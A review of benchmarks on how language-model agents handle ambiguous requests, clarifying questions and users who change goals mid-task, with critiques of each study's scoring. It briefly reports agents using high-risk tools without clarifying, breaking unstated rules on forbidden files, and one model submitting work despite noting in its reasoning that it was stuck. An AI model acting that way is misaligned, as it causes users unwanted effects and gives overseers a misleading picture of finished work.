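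GPT-4.1-mini scored about 30% lower on image tasks after three exchanges about a text task than after three exchanges of the same image task. When it switched from images to text, its score dropped by only 3%. Earlier examples of the same task show the model what kind of answer to give, so some of the 30% drop may come from lacking those examples rather than from interference by the text task.

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested three things that a customer-service agent has to do when a conversation wanders:

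- **Keep a rule:** the user asks for answers of at most five sentences, talks about unrelated topics, and then asks something that invites a long answer, such as the whole history of the Byzantine Empire.
- **Choose a tool:** the user mixes requests about the weather, news, calculations, share prices, recipes and definitions, and the model has to pick the right tool.
- **Extract a reservation:** the model has to give the final date, time and number of people after a conversation with changes of mind, small talk or mentions of other people's bookings.

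GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each condition, and nine models attempted them. The table lists the percentage correct first with a single message and then in the dialogue.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a rule | 96 → 63 | 96 → 89 | 92 → 54 | 80 → 39 |
| Choose a tool | 100 → 99 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 77 |
| Extract a reservation | 100 → 86 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 86 |

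Models had the most trouble keeping the rule, although the user never withdrew it. Dropping a requirement that still applies is the opposite of a stale-intent error. Choosing a tool was easy for the commercial models but not for several smaller ones. Average accuracy fell from 98% when a dialogue involved two tools to 64% with five, then rose to 71% with six. In one example, the user asked for a share price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model chose the share-price tool both times.

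Myung argues that length alone does not explain the broken rules, because accuracy fell from 40% at five turns to 15% at eight, then rose to 25% at eleven. Myung also cites a peak of 96% at ten turns, but the detailed results list that figure under tool selection, and the argument is weaker without it.

In the reservation task, models got every detail right in 86% of the dialogues with small talk and 85% of those with a change of mind. Dialogues could combine several complications, so these scores don't show that small talk is almost as harmful as a real revision. In one published example, the user wants a table at seven and mentions that a friend booked for six, but the paper gives six as the correct time and seven as the model's mistake. The two columns were probably swapped, but people checked only a sample of the labels. If the labels themselves are wrong, some correct answers may have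 been counted as errors.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark with longer conversations in which the user can return to an earlier topic. Each topic has its own requirements for the answer, such as a length or a forbidden word, and the simulated user adds, changes and removes requirements. When the user returns to a topic, the model has to recover that topic's requirements and apply the latest changes. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, which represents a user running out of patience.

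Ten models each took part in 150 of these conversations. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 3.9 fully correct turns. Averaged over the conversations, 66.4% of GPT-5's turns were fully correct. Every conversation ends with three failures, so a model that lasts 19 turns can score at most 84%.

Many conversations ended around turns 4–5 and 11–12. Jia and colleagues conclude that models start to lose track of interleaved topics at these points. The endings at turns 4–5 have a simpler explanation, since a conversation can't end until the model has failed three times, and weak models do that almost immediately.

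Many failures also had little to do with topics. The hardest requirement was to use certain keywords an exact number of times. Models met it in 36% of cases on average, with GPT-5 at 91% and Grok 4 Fast at 9%. EvolIF does not test the same requirements in conversations that stay on one topic, so it cannot measure the effect of changing topics.

### Digressions that leave the task unchanged

Very little evidence separates the effect of a side topic from the effect of the text it adds. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes the evidence on conversation length itself as "scant". In Intent-Eval, clarifying questions lowered accuracy without changing the task, but they were about the task, so they were not a side topic.

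Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, come closest to testing a pure digression. They took four of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces and inserted one or two extra user messages into each conversation. Across six models, empty messages such as "Um" and repetitions of earlier messages lowered performance by 2.5–3%. Remarks related to the task but irrelevant to solving it lowered performance by about 7.9%, and adding more of them lowered it further.

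All three versions add one or two turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference. But Singh and colleagues did not match the amount of text, and a digression of several sentences is much longer than "Um". Some of the digressions may also have been relevant. A language model wrote them by imitating an example in which the user asks about free meeting rooms, then remarks that it is a good idea to consider other locations or a virtual meeting. An agent could reasonably take that remark as part of the request.

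*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as agents on 89 travel and restaurant bookings and 157 airline and retail tasks, in which they had to change records in a database. In one condition, the simulated user kept bringing up personal interests, such as asking for sightseeing advice while booking a train, and complained if the agent ignored them. The researchers checked that the user had still given the agent everything it needed.

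These digressions lowered the success rate by an average of 29.1% relative to a cooperative user, more than impatience, incomplete messages or requests for unavailable services did. The drop varied widely between models. On the travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 77.8% to 57.3%.

Part of this loss again comes from unfinished tasks. The agents had 30 steps for each task, so replying to small talk or a complaint left fewer for the booking. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, received the most complaints and ran out of steps much more often than with a cooperative user. In the travel and restaurant tasks, agents more often made no booking. Shim and colleagues report that 30 steps were enough to complete the tasks, but they did not compare the digressions with equally long messages about the task.

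Even GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on travel and restaurant bookings fell from 88.2% when the user sent very short or unfinished messages to 76.1% when the user also digressed.

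## Tests of whether agents ask before acting on an ambiguous command

An agent should ask before it acts when a wrong guess would, on average, be worse for the user than being asked a question. Robots were an early test case because a robot that guesses wrong can break things.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave, so the robot should find out which one the person means. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

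1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, and its probability for each option becomes that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

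The threshold comes from N example commands for which the researchers know the right action. The model scores the right action for each command, and the program sorts these scores from highest to lowest. If the user accepts a failure rate of ε, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the model gave the right actions in nine examples scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. If the user accepts a 20% failure rate, the threshold is the eighth-highest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.30. If the model then gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot acts. If the user accepts only a 10% failure rate, the threshold drops to 0.10 and the robot asks in both cases.

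The method works because a new command is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its right action has an 80% chance of scoring at least as high as the eighth example. If the person always picks the right action when the robot offers it, the robot chooses correctly at least 80% of the time. This figure is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for their particular set.

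The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate, but the robot has to ask for help more often when they are poor. On kitchen commands with a target of 85%, the language models PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 both led to the right plan 87% of the time. The robot needed help on 67% of commands with PaLM-2L and would have needed it on 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. The robot using PaLM-2L completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

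This calculation assumes that new commands come from the same distribution as the examples and are independent of each other, but a changing dialogue can break these assumptions. In a longer task, each step depends on the steps before it. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of steps as one example and give it the score of its lowest-scoring step, so correct actions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give the sequence a score of 0.4. The steps may then depend on each other, but new sequences must still come from the same distribution as the example sequences.

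The guarantee no longer holds if real users change their minds but nobody in the examples did. An agent with an outdated shortlist, as in the restaurant booking, could then give a single wrong option a high score and act without asking.

Other researchers have since tried many ways of deciding when a model should ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* lists planning that accounts for uncertainty, asking questions before work begins, and training on simulated outcomes of asking and answering. It criticizes these methods for relying on a confidence threshold and treating an answer as equally useful at any point in the task. The benchmarks below mostly give the agent a way to ask and leave the decision to the model, with no guarantee.

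### Faulty requests and the effect of asking

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, tested seven models on requests with deliberate faults. Despite the benchmark's name, the user's intent does not drift. The request is faulty from the start, while the goal behind it stays the same. There are four kinds of fault:

- **Hidden intention:** the wording doesn't reveal what the user is trying to achieve.
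- **False premise:** the request assumes something untrue, as when a user wants to move a booking that doesn't exist.
- **Missing parameter:** a necessary value is absent or buried among distracting details.
- **Ambiguous expression:** the wording fits more than one thing.

Some tasks involved operating systems and databases, where the agent could check the current state. Others involved online services, where it received only the replies to its calls. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of three models could solve it from the original request.

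The agent could ask for a value, offer a choice, propose an alternative, seek confirmation of a risky step or report an obstacle. The simulated users who answered all knew the true goal, but each had one of five temperaments: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant or spontaneous.

The table gives averages over the seven models. Losses are relative to the score with the original request, and gains are in percentage points.

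| Fault | Systems and databases: loss without asking | Systems and databases: gain from asking | Online services: loss without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intention | 44% | 8.9 | 18% |
| False premise | 41% | 8.4 | 34% |
| Missing parameter | 50% | 19.8 | 20% |
| Ambiguous expression | 46% | 14.8 | 13% |

In systems and databases, every model did better on every kind of fault when it could ask questions. Asking helped most with missing parameters, where one answer can supply the value. Scores still stayed below those on the original tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 84.8% of the original tasks, 46.3% when a parameter was missing, and 68.7% when a parameter was missing but it could ask. The gains for GPT-5.2 are uncertain because the paper gives two different scores for it when it could not ask, such as 50% and 26% for hidden intentions.

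Giving agents the option to ask made them perform worse with online services, by about 25 points for ambiguous expressions. Bao and colleagues found two causes. Some agents stopped following the strict format for tool calls once they started conversing. Others consulted the user when the service returned a technical error, then gave up on tasks they could have finished. In both cases the agent handled the conversation badly, so the drop doesn't show that the user's answers were harmful.

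Many of the faulty service requests may also not have needed a clarifying question. Qwen3 solved 68.6% of the service tasks when given the original requests and 75.3% when given the ambiguous versions. Ambiguity should not make a task easier, so probably either the agent could still work out what to do or the grading was so lenient that wrong guesses passed. In either case, a question would help little and add another opportunity for error.

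The agents were often reckless when working with systems and databases. When a request had a false premise or a missing parameter, they held off on using high-risk tools until they had clarified the request in only about 29% of cases. They did so in nearly 60% of cases with hidden intentions.

The success rate also depended on the type of user answering, averaging 70% with spontaneous users, who decide quickly, and 57% with avoidant users, who hesitate to give details.

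### Looking something up instead of asking

An agent can often resolve an ambiguity without asking the user. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with an in-car assistant that has 58 tools for navigation, climate control, calendars and other functions. If a driver asks to go to "my meeting", for instance, such an assistant could find the address in the calendar. If the calendar showed two meetings at the same time, it would have to ask.

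Fifty of the 240 tasks contain one of the two kinds of ambiguity. Under its instructions, the agent must look for the answer itself before asking the driver. The agent fails if it acts on a wrong guess, even if it corrects the action later, because an unexpected movement of the car's equipment could distract the driver. It also fails if it asks for something it could have looked up.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table compares the percentage of tasks it solved at least once with the percentage it solved every time.

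| Model | Ambiguous tasks: at least once | Ambiguous tasks: every time | Ordinary tasks: at least once | Ordinary tasks: every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70 | 42 | 85 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66 | 38 | 86 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 36 | 88 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 32 | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 22 | 69 | 57 |

GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 ambiguous tasks every time and never solved 16. It solved the other 16 only some of the time, so it could find the right approach to those tasks, but not reliably.

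Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they examined on ambiguous tasks to premature action, which includes asking too early as well as guessing. GPT-5 often asked the driver a question before checking the car's data, and telling it to ask more often would not fix that.

The simulated driver caused some of the failures. In a separate check over five runs, GPT-5 missed a perfect record on four of the 50 ambiguous tasks only because of the simulated driver's mistakes. Such mistakes especially affect a measure that requires success on every run.

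### Whether models answer earlier as a dialogue goes on

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models would ask a question or answer an ambiguous request at each turn of an ordinary chat, without tools. The test combined 1,020 requests with six kinds of simulated user to make 6,120 dialogues of two or three turns.

The model should always ask a clarifying question first. If the user then gives a precise answer or refuses to say more, the model should answer. If the reply is vague, off the subject, contradictory or factually wrong, the model should normally ask again.

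Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, and that this tendency grows as the dialogue gets longer. Average accuracy across the ten models falls from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third.

Much of this fall seems to come from how the comparison by length is scored. Llama-3.1-8B made the right choice 53.4% of the time at the first turn and, in a separate set of results, 71.2% of the time at the second. Multiplying the two gives 38.0%, which is exactly its second-turn score in the comparison by length. The same calculation comes within one point for each of the other nine models. The comparison therefore appears to count a dialogue as correct only if every choice so far was right, and such a score tends to fall as the dialogue gets longer even if the model gets no worse.

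The separate results show little change between the first two turns. On average, the models asked a question 77% of the time at the first turn and 78% of the time when the user's reply called for another, and they answered too early in the remaining cases. The small Qwen-2.5-7B was an exception, asking 87% of the time at the first turn but only 45% when it needed to ask again. The dialogues last only two or three turns, so they can't show what happens in the much longer conversations people have with agents.

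### Software tasks with missing details

Programmers' requests often omit several details, and an agent may discover this only after reading some of the code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, which removed details such as code and error messages. A simulated user had the full report and could answer the agent's questions about it.

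When the researchers required agents to ask, the answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Unless explicitly prompted to ask, the agents almost never did, even when the report was severely incomplete.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to see. They edited 300 software and database tasks so that each had three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, most of which become apparent only during the work. One database question, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent had a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about these gaps.

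The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then when it had to ask for them. It also shows the share of missing details that each model asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Task and model | Tasks solved | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 86 → 17 | 23 | 54 |
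| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 → 35 | 59 | 36 |
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 → 39 | 61 | 54 |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67 → 1 | 27 | 52 |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 → 5 | 36 | 48 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 → 9 | 35 | 26 |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that an agent can hardly ever solve without resolving every gap. An agent that independently finds each of four gaps 60% of the time will find all four in only 13% of attempts. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, and it is still low, particularly in software.

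GPT-5.4 seldom detected missing information and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it had to ask its questions without access to the database, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

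*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The study ran each of five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and versions with an unclear goal, context or constraint. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to do with it.

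In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in about 9–11% of runs with unclear requests. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 27%. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model, so developers may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how well the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would clarify everything the user had left unclear. With complete requests, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

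| What is unclear | Success without an answer | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Even the optimistic estimates are less than half the success rate with complete requests, mainly because agents rarely asked questions. Some of the failures in runs where questions went unanswered also count unfairly against the agents, because an agent that rightly stopped to ask about a missing goal could not finish the task.

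The zero for missing constraints has a different cause. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks but always broke an unstated rule, such as a ban on opening certain files. An agent that sees no sign of a rule has little reason to ask about it. It can avoid some violations by handling private data carefully, but it can't ask about every restriction a user might have in mind.

### Needless questions

An agent that asks about everything would never miss a gap, but it is of little use. Trinh and colleagues therefore score an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

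Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both errors by giving agents either the full report or the shortened one. They used a neutral prompt, which allowed questions if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt, which described questions as critical to success. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of shortened reports for which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the percentage of full reports for which it asked any.

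| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more questions about all reports, including complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more about incomplete reports and less about complete ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when encouraged to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code first and asked later would appear not to have noticed the missing information.

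Studying the code first can spare the user some questions. When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per task and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but the two obtained similar amounts of information. Claude usually explored the code and then asked about what it could not find there. Qwen often asked right away, including about details that were in the code.

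Some models also keep asking after the user has finished answering. In the chat dialogues of Luo and colleagues, the ten models asked another question in 34% of cases after a precise reply and in 56% after a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after more than 85% of refusals. The benchmark counts an immediate answer as correct here, which is reasonable for a chatbot that can state its assumptions. An agent about to pay a non-refundable deposit might do better to stop.

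In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used longer interviews to test more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026. A simulated user asked for a game, an app or a website in about a dozen words. The model could then ask questions for up to 20 rounds before it wrote a full description of the software. The researchers compared each description with a list of requirements, which had 193 items on average.

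Most questions uncovered none of these requirements. With an expert user who gave detailed answers, 36% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions and 46% of Claude Opus 5's revealed at least one. With a vague user, the figures dropped to 8% and 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague user.

A good question can uncover nothing if a vague user gives a useless reply. Among six models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share of productive questions but wrote the most accurate descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share but wrote the second-least accurate descriptions. A model can fill many gaps from general knowledge of what such software needs, though GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had an advantage because it also played the user.

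*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success in software tasks, then uses the results to train a model to ask about the kinds that matter most. This could reduce the number of questions when the user's goal is fixed. However, Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that when users changed their minds, new requirements often emerged only after several rounds, so a model that stopped early to save the user time would have missed them.

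## Tests in which the goal changes while the agent is acting

Unlike an agent that only writes text, an agent that has acted on an outdated requirement can leave effects outside the conversation. For example, if the user moves a dinner from Thursday to Friday after the agent has booked a table, the Thursday reservation still stands. The agent has to revise its plan and decide which earlier steps to keep, undo or redo.

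### What earlier actions leave behind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** the agent can undo it exactly, such as creating a file.
- **Compensable:** the agent can only make up for it, such as by cancelling a ticket for a fee or correcting an email.
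- **Irreversible:** nothing acceptable can make up for it, as when the agent deletes the only copy of some data.

Suppose that the agent in the restaurant example can also edit a calendar, send emails and buy parking, and that it booked Casa Nina for Thursday right after turn 2. At turn 4, the user moves the dinner to Friday.

| Earlier step | Class | What the agent should do now |
|---|---|---|
| Read the menus of restaurants in the centre | Idempotent | Keep the results |
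| Checked which restaurants had free tables on Thursday | Idempotent | Check again for Friday |
| Put the dinner in the user's calendar | Reversible | Move the entry |
| Reserved a table, with a £10 cancellation fee | Compensable | Cancel, pay the fee and book Friday |
| Emailed the guests | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Bought non-refundable parking for Thursday | Irreversible | Tell the user the money is lost |

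The order matters too, because an agent that cancels the Thursday booking before finding a free table on Friday may leave the user with no table. When the user drops the vegan condition at turn 5, the agent has nothing to undo, although the user might now prefer Lido.

Zhai and colleagues argue that no planner or model, however good, can avoid the fee or recover the parking money once the agent has acted. The agent can prevent such losses by leaving costly steps until last or by checking with the user first.

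They also compared ways for an agent to respond when the user changes the goal. The agent, DeepSeek-V3, used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report, and the user's change contradicted something the agent had already done. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
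| Accept it but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to just before the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict worked about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer steps. It helped most when the user narrowed the request, and not at all when the user only added something. But these figures probably overstate how well the method would work in general. In the published example, the conflicting step was the last of nine, so the agent had only one step to undo, and the average of 0.8 discarded steps suggests that this was typical. The agent would have more to undo if the user changed the date once it had already emailed everyone.

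### Working out which results are still valid

An agent that has changed nothing outside itself may still have spent time and money on results it could reuse. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, gives the example of an agent that searches for hotels, filters them by location, then filters the remainder by rating. If the user also wants to see reviews, the agent can keep every result. If the user no longer wants "the fancy options", the agent can drop the rating filter and keep the hotels it filtered by location. But if the user would rather be near the airport, the agent must redo both filters. The rating requirement hasn't changed, but the agent applied it to hotels in the wrong place.

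An agent can't always tell whether an earlier result is still valid by looking at one step at a time. It needs to know what each result depends on. In the restaurant booking, suppose the agent has already listed places with vegan menus when the user moves the dinner to Friday. If it made the list from all restaurants in the centre, the list is still valid. If it made the list only from those with a free table on Thursday, the list may leave out places that are free on Friday. The vegan requirement is the same in both cases, so a rule that considers only that requirement must give the same answer both times, and one of those answers will be wrong or wasteful. Chowdhury proves this in general.

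When the user changed the goal during simulated travel tasks, keeping the results that were still valid cost 43% less on average than starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each result separately, and 90% when it classified the user's change once and a program worked out which results that change affected. In a second, artificial test, GPT-4o reused 30 outdated results when judging them separately and none with the program. The method requires a complete record of what each step depended on, and it doesn't cover actions with lasting effects, such as a paid reservation.

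Chowdhury also ran GPT-5 on 120 tasks with real tool calls. GPT-5 succeeded on 11% of them when it kept its earlier work and the full message history, no better than when it started again. Success rose to 52% when a short summary of what was done and what remained replaced the history. An agent may therefore be able to reuse its earlier work but be hindered by the conversation that produced it.

### Changes in the middle of web tasks

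*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, built from 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an incomplete or incorrect request and a later message that fixed it by adding, correcting or withdrawing a detail. The researchers first let the agent work on the initial request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the later message, and let the agent continue.

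One task asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer, and by how much. The agent has already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point when the user asks to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message but leaves the old starting point in the web form, a stale-intent error that makes it report times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent edits the field and has the map recalculate the route before answering.

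The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded, first when the message never arrived and then when it did. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
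| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other models also gained little after the first ten.

When agents failed to recover after a detail was added, they used more tokens or actions. On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the added detail, it wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four tasks with an addition that it had solved without one, and it took about 22 more actions on these. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only because of the addition, it needed about two fewer actions than without it.

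These comparisons show that agents use the new information, but not how much the interruption hurts their performance. The baseline agent never receives the message, yet the researchers grade it on the final request, so it is bound to fail most tasks. Without a single-turn condition, we can't tell how many of the 45% of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after an addition were too hard for it even without the interruption.

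The same problem affects the tests with several messages. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three, but each message supplied something necessary, so the increase doesn't show that repeated changes help. The retraction results have another weakness. Every message was supposed to change the right answer, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved 50 of the 165 tasks without learning that the user had withdrawn a condition. In those 50 tasks, either the condition made no difference or the agent had ignored it from the start.

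Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, object to changing the goal at a fixed percentage of a run, because one agent may have finished searching by then while another is still filling in the form. In their 181 web tasks, the user changes the goal when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results. When they compared agents on a sample of tasks, the earliest and latest to reach the same stage were at least 36 percentage points of a run apart in half of the tasks.

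DynaRev also includes conditional changes. For example, a user who wants a daytime flight may accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The agent has to check the prices to find out which requirement applies. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option was now acceptable but chose the more expensive one.

Five recent models met every requirement in only 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%. The models adjusted their behaviour appropriately right after about two-thirds of the changes, but this only weakly predicted whether they would meet the new requirements in the end. Claude Opus 5.5 finally met an average of 68% of a change's requirements when it had reacted appropriately and 63% when it had not. An agent that never reached a stage also lost credit for requirements the user hadn't yet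 mentioned, so some of these failures were unrelated to how the agent handled a change.

On 30 tasks with only additions, the researchers included the single-turn condition that InterruptBench lacks, in which the agent gets every requirement at the start. Across models and tasks, adding requirements along the way improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on both sets of websites, while GPT-6.1 Sol did better on both. Most agents needed more steps when requirements were added along the way. The change itself may therefore explain little of the failure, at least for additions. The researchers did not run this comparison for replaced requirements, where an agent has more to undo.

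They also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with different ways of continuing after the goal changed. Combining all the instructions into one updated request, but leaving the browser as it was, raised the average share of requirements met from 65% to 72%. Resetting the browser as well lowered it to 53%, partly because the agent had to repeat its work within the same limit of 100 steps. As in Chowdhury's trial with GPT-5, it helped to rewrite the record of the user's requests but keep the work already done.

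### Recovery time in customer service

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly an agent switches to a customer's new goal. The benchmark has 315 tasks in banking, air travel and retail, although the abstract reports 2,835 "task sequences". A banking customer might ask the agent to unlock a card, then ask it to dispute a charge. The simulated customer has one of five personas, such as a distracted person, an impatient business traveller or someone who suspects a scam.

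The researchers use four measures:

- **Task success:** a weighted average of taking the right actions (45%), following the expected behaviour (30%) and giving the customer the right information (25%). An agent can earn partial credit.
- **Tool efficiency:** 0.6 times the share of tool calls that run successfully, plus 0.4 times the share with valid inputs.
- **Redundancy:** the share of calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or go beyond two calls to the same function.
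- **Recovery time:** the number of turns from the customer's change of goal until the agent acknowledges it, makes a relevant tool call, and achieves the new goal.

If the customer raises the disputed charge at turn 10 and the agent acknowledges it at turn 12, calls the right tool at turn 13 and files the dispute at turn 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The researchers count a change as "recovered" once the agent acknowledges it, provided the agent doesn't transfer the customer to a human, so a change can count as recovered even if the agent never files the dispute.

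The table gives percentages for the newly written tasks in two of the domains.

| Domain and model | Task success | Changes recovered | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel: GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 13.5 |
| Air travel: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 24.1 |
| Air travel: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 48.6 | 14.5 |
| Retail: GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6 | 89.5 | 65.4 |
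| Retail: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 66.5 |

In retail, GPT-4o acknowledged far more goal changes than Gemini 2.5 Flash but completed no more of the work. The models had similar tool efficiency scores because nearly all their calls had valid inputs. The redundancy figures may overstate waste, since an agent that looks up five different orders exceeds the limit of two calls without repeating itself.

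These models are now old. The test is also easy in one respect, because the simulated customer often announces the change. In most changes, the customer switches to another service request, which leaves the earlier work valid. For example, an agent that has locked a card doesn't need to lock it again when the customer asks to file a dispute. The benchmark therefore measures how fast an agent switches to a new request more than how well it corrects its earlier work.

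### Coding with a user who reacts

Several benchmarks simulate how programmers can look at an agent's work after each turn and respond to it. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user starts with an incomplete request, inspects the agent's files and then adds or revises requirements. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructs 109 tasks from recorded sessions and finds that stronger agents generally succeed more often and need fewer corrections. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses longer tasks and four kinds of user drawn from real interactions.

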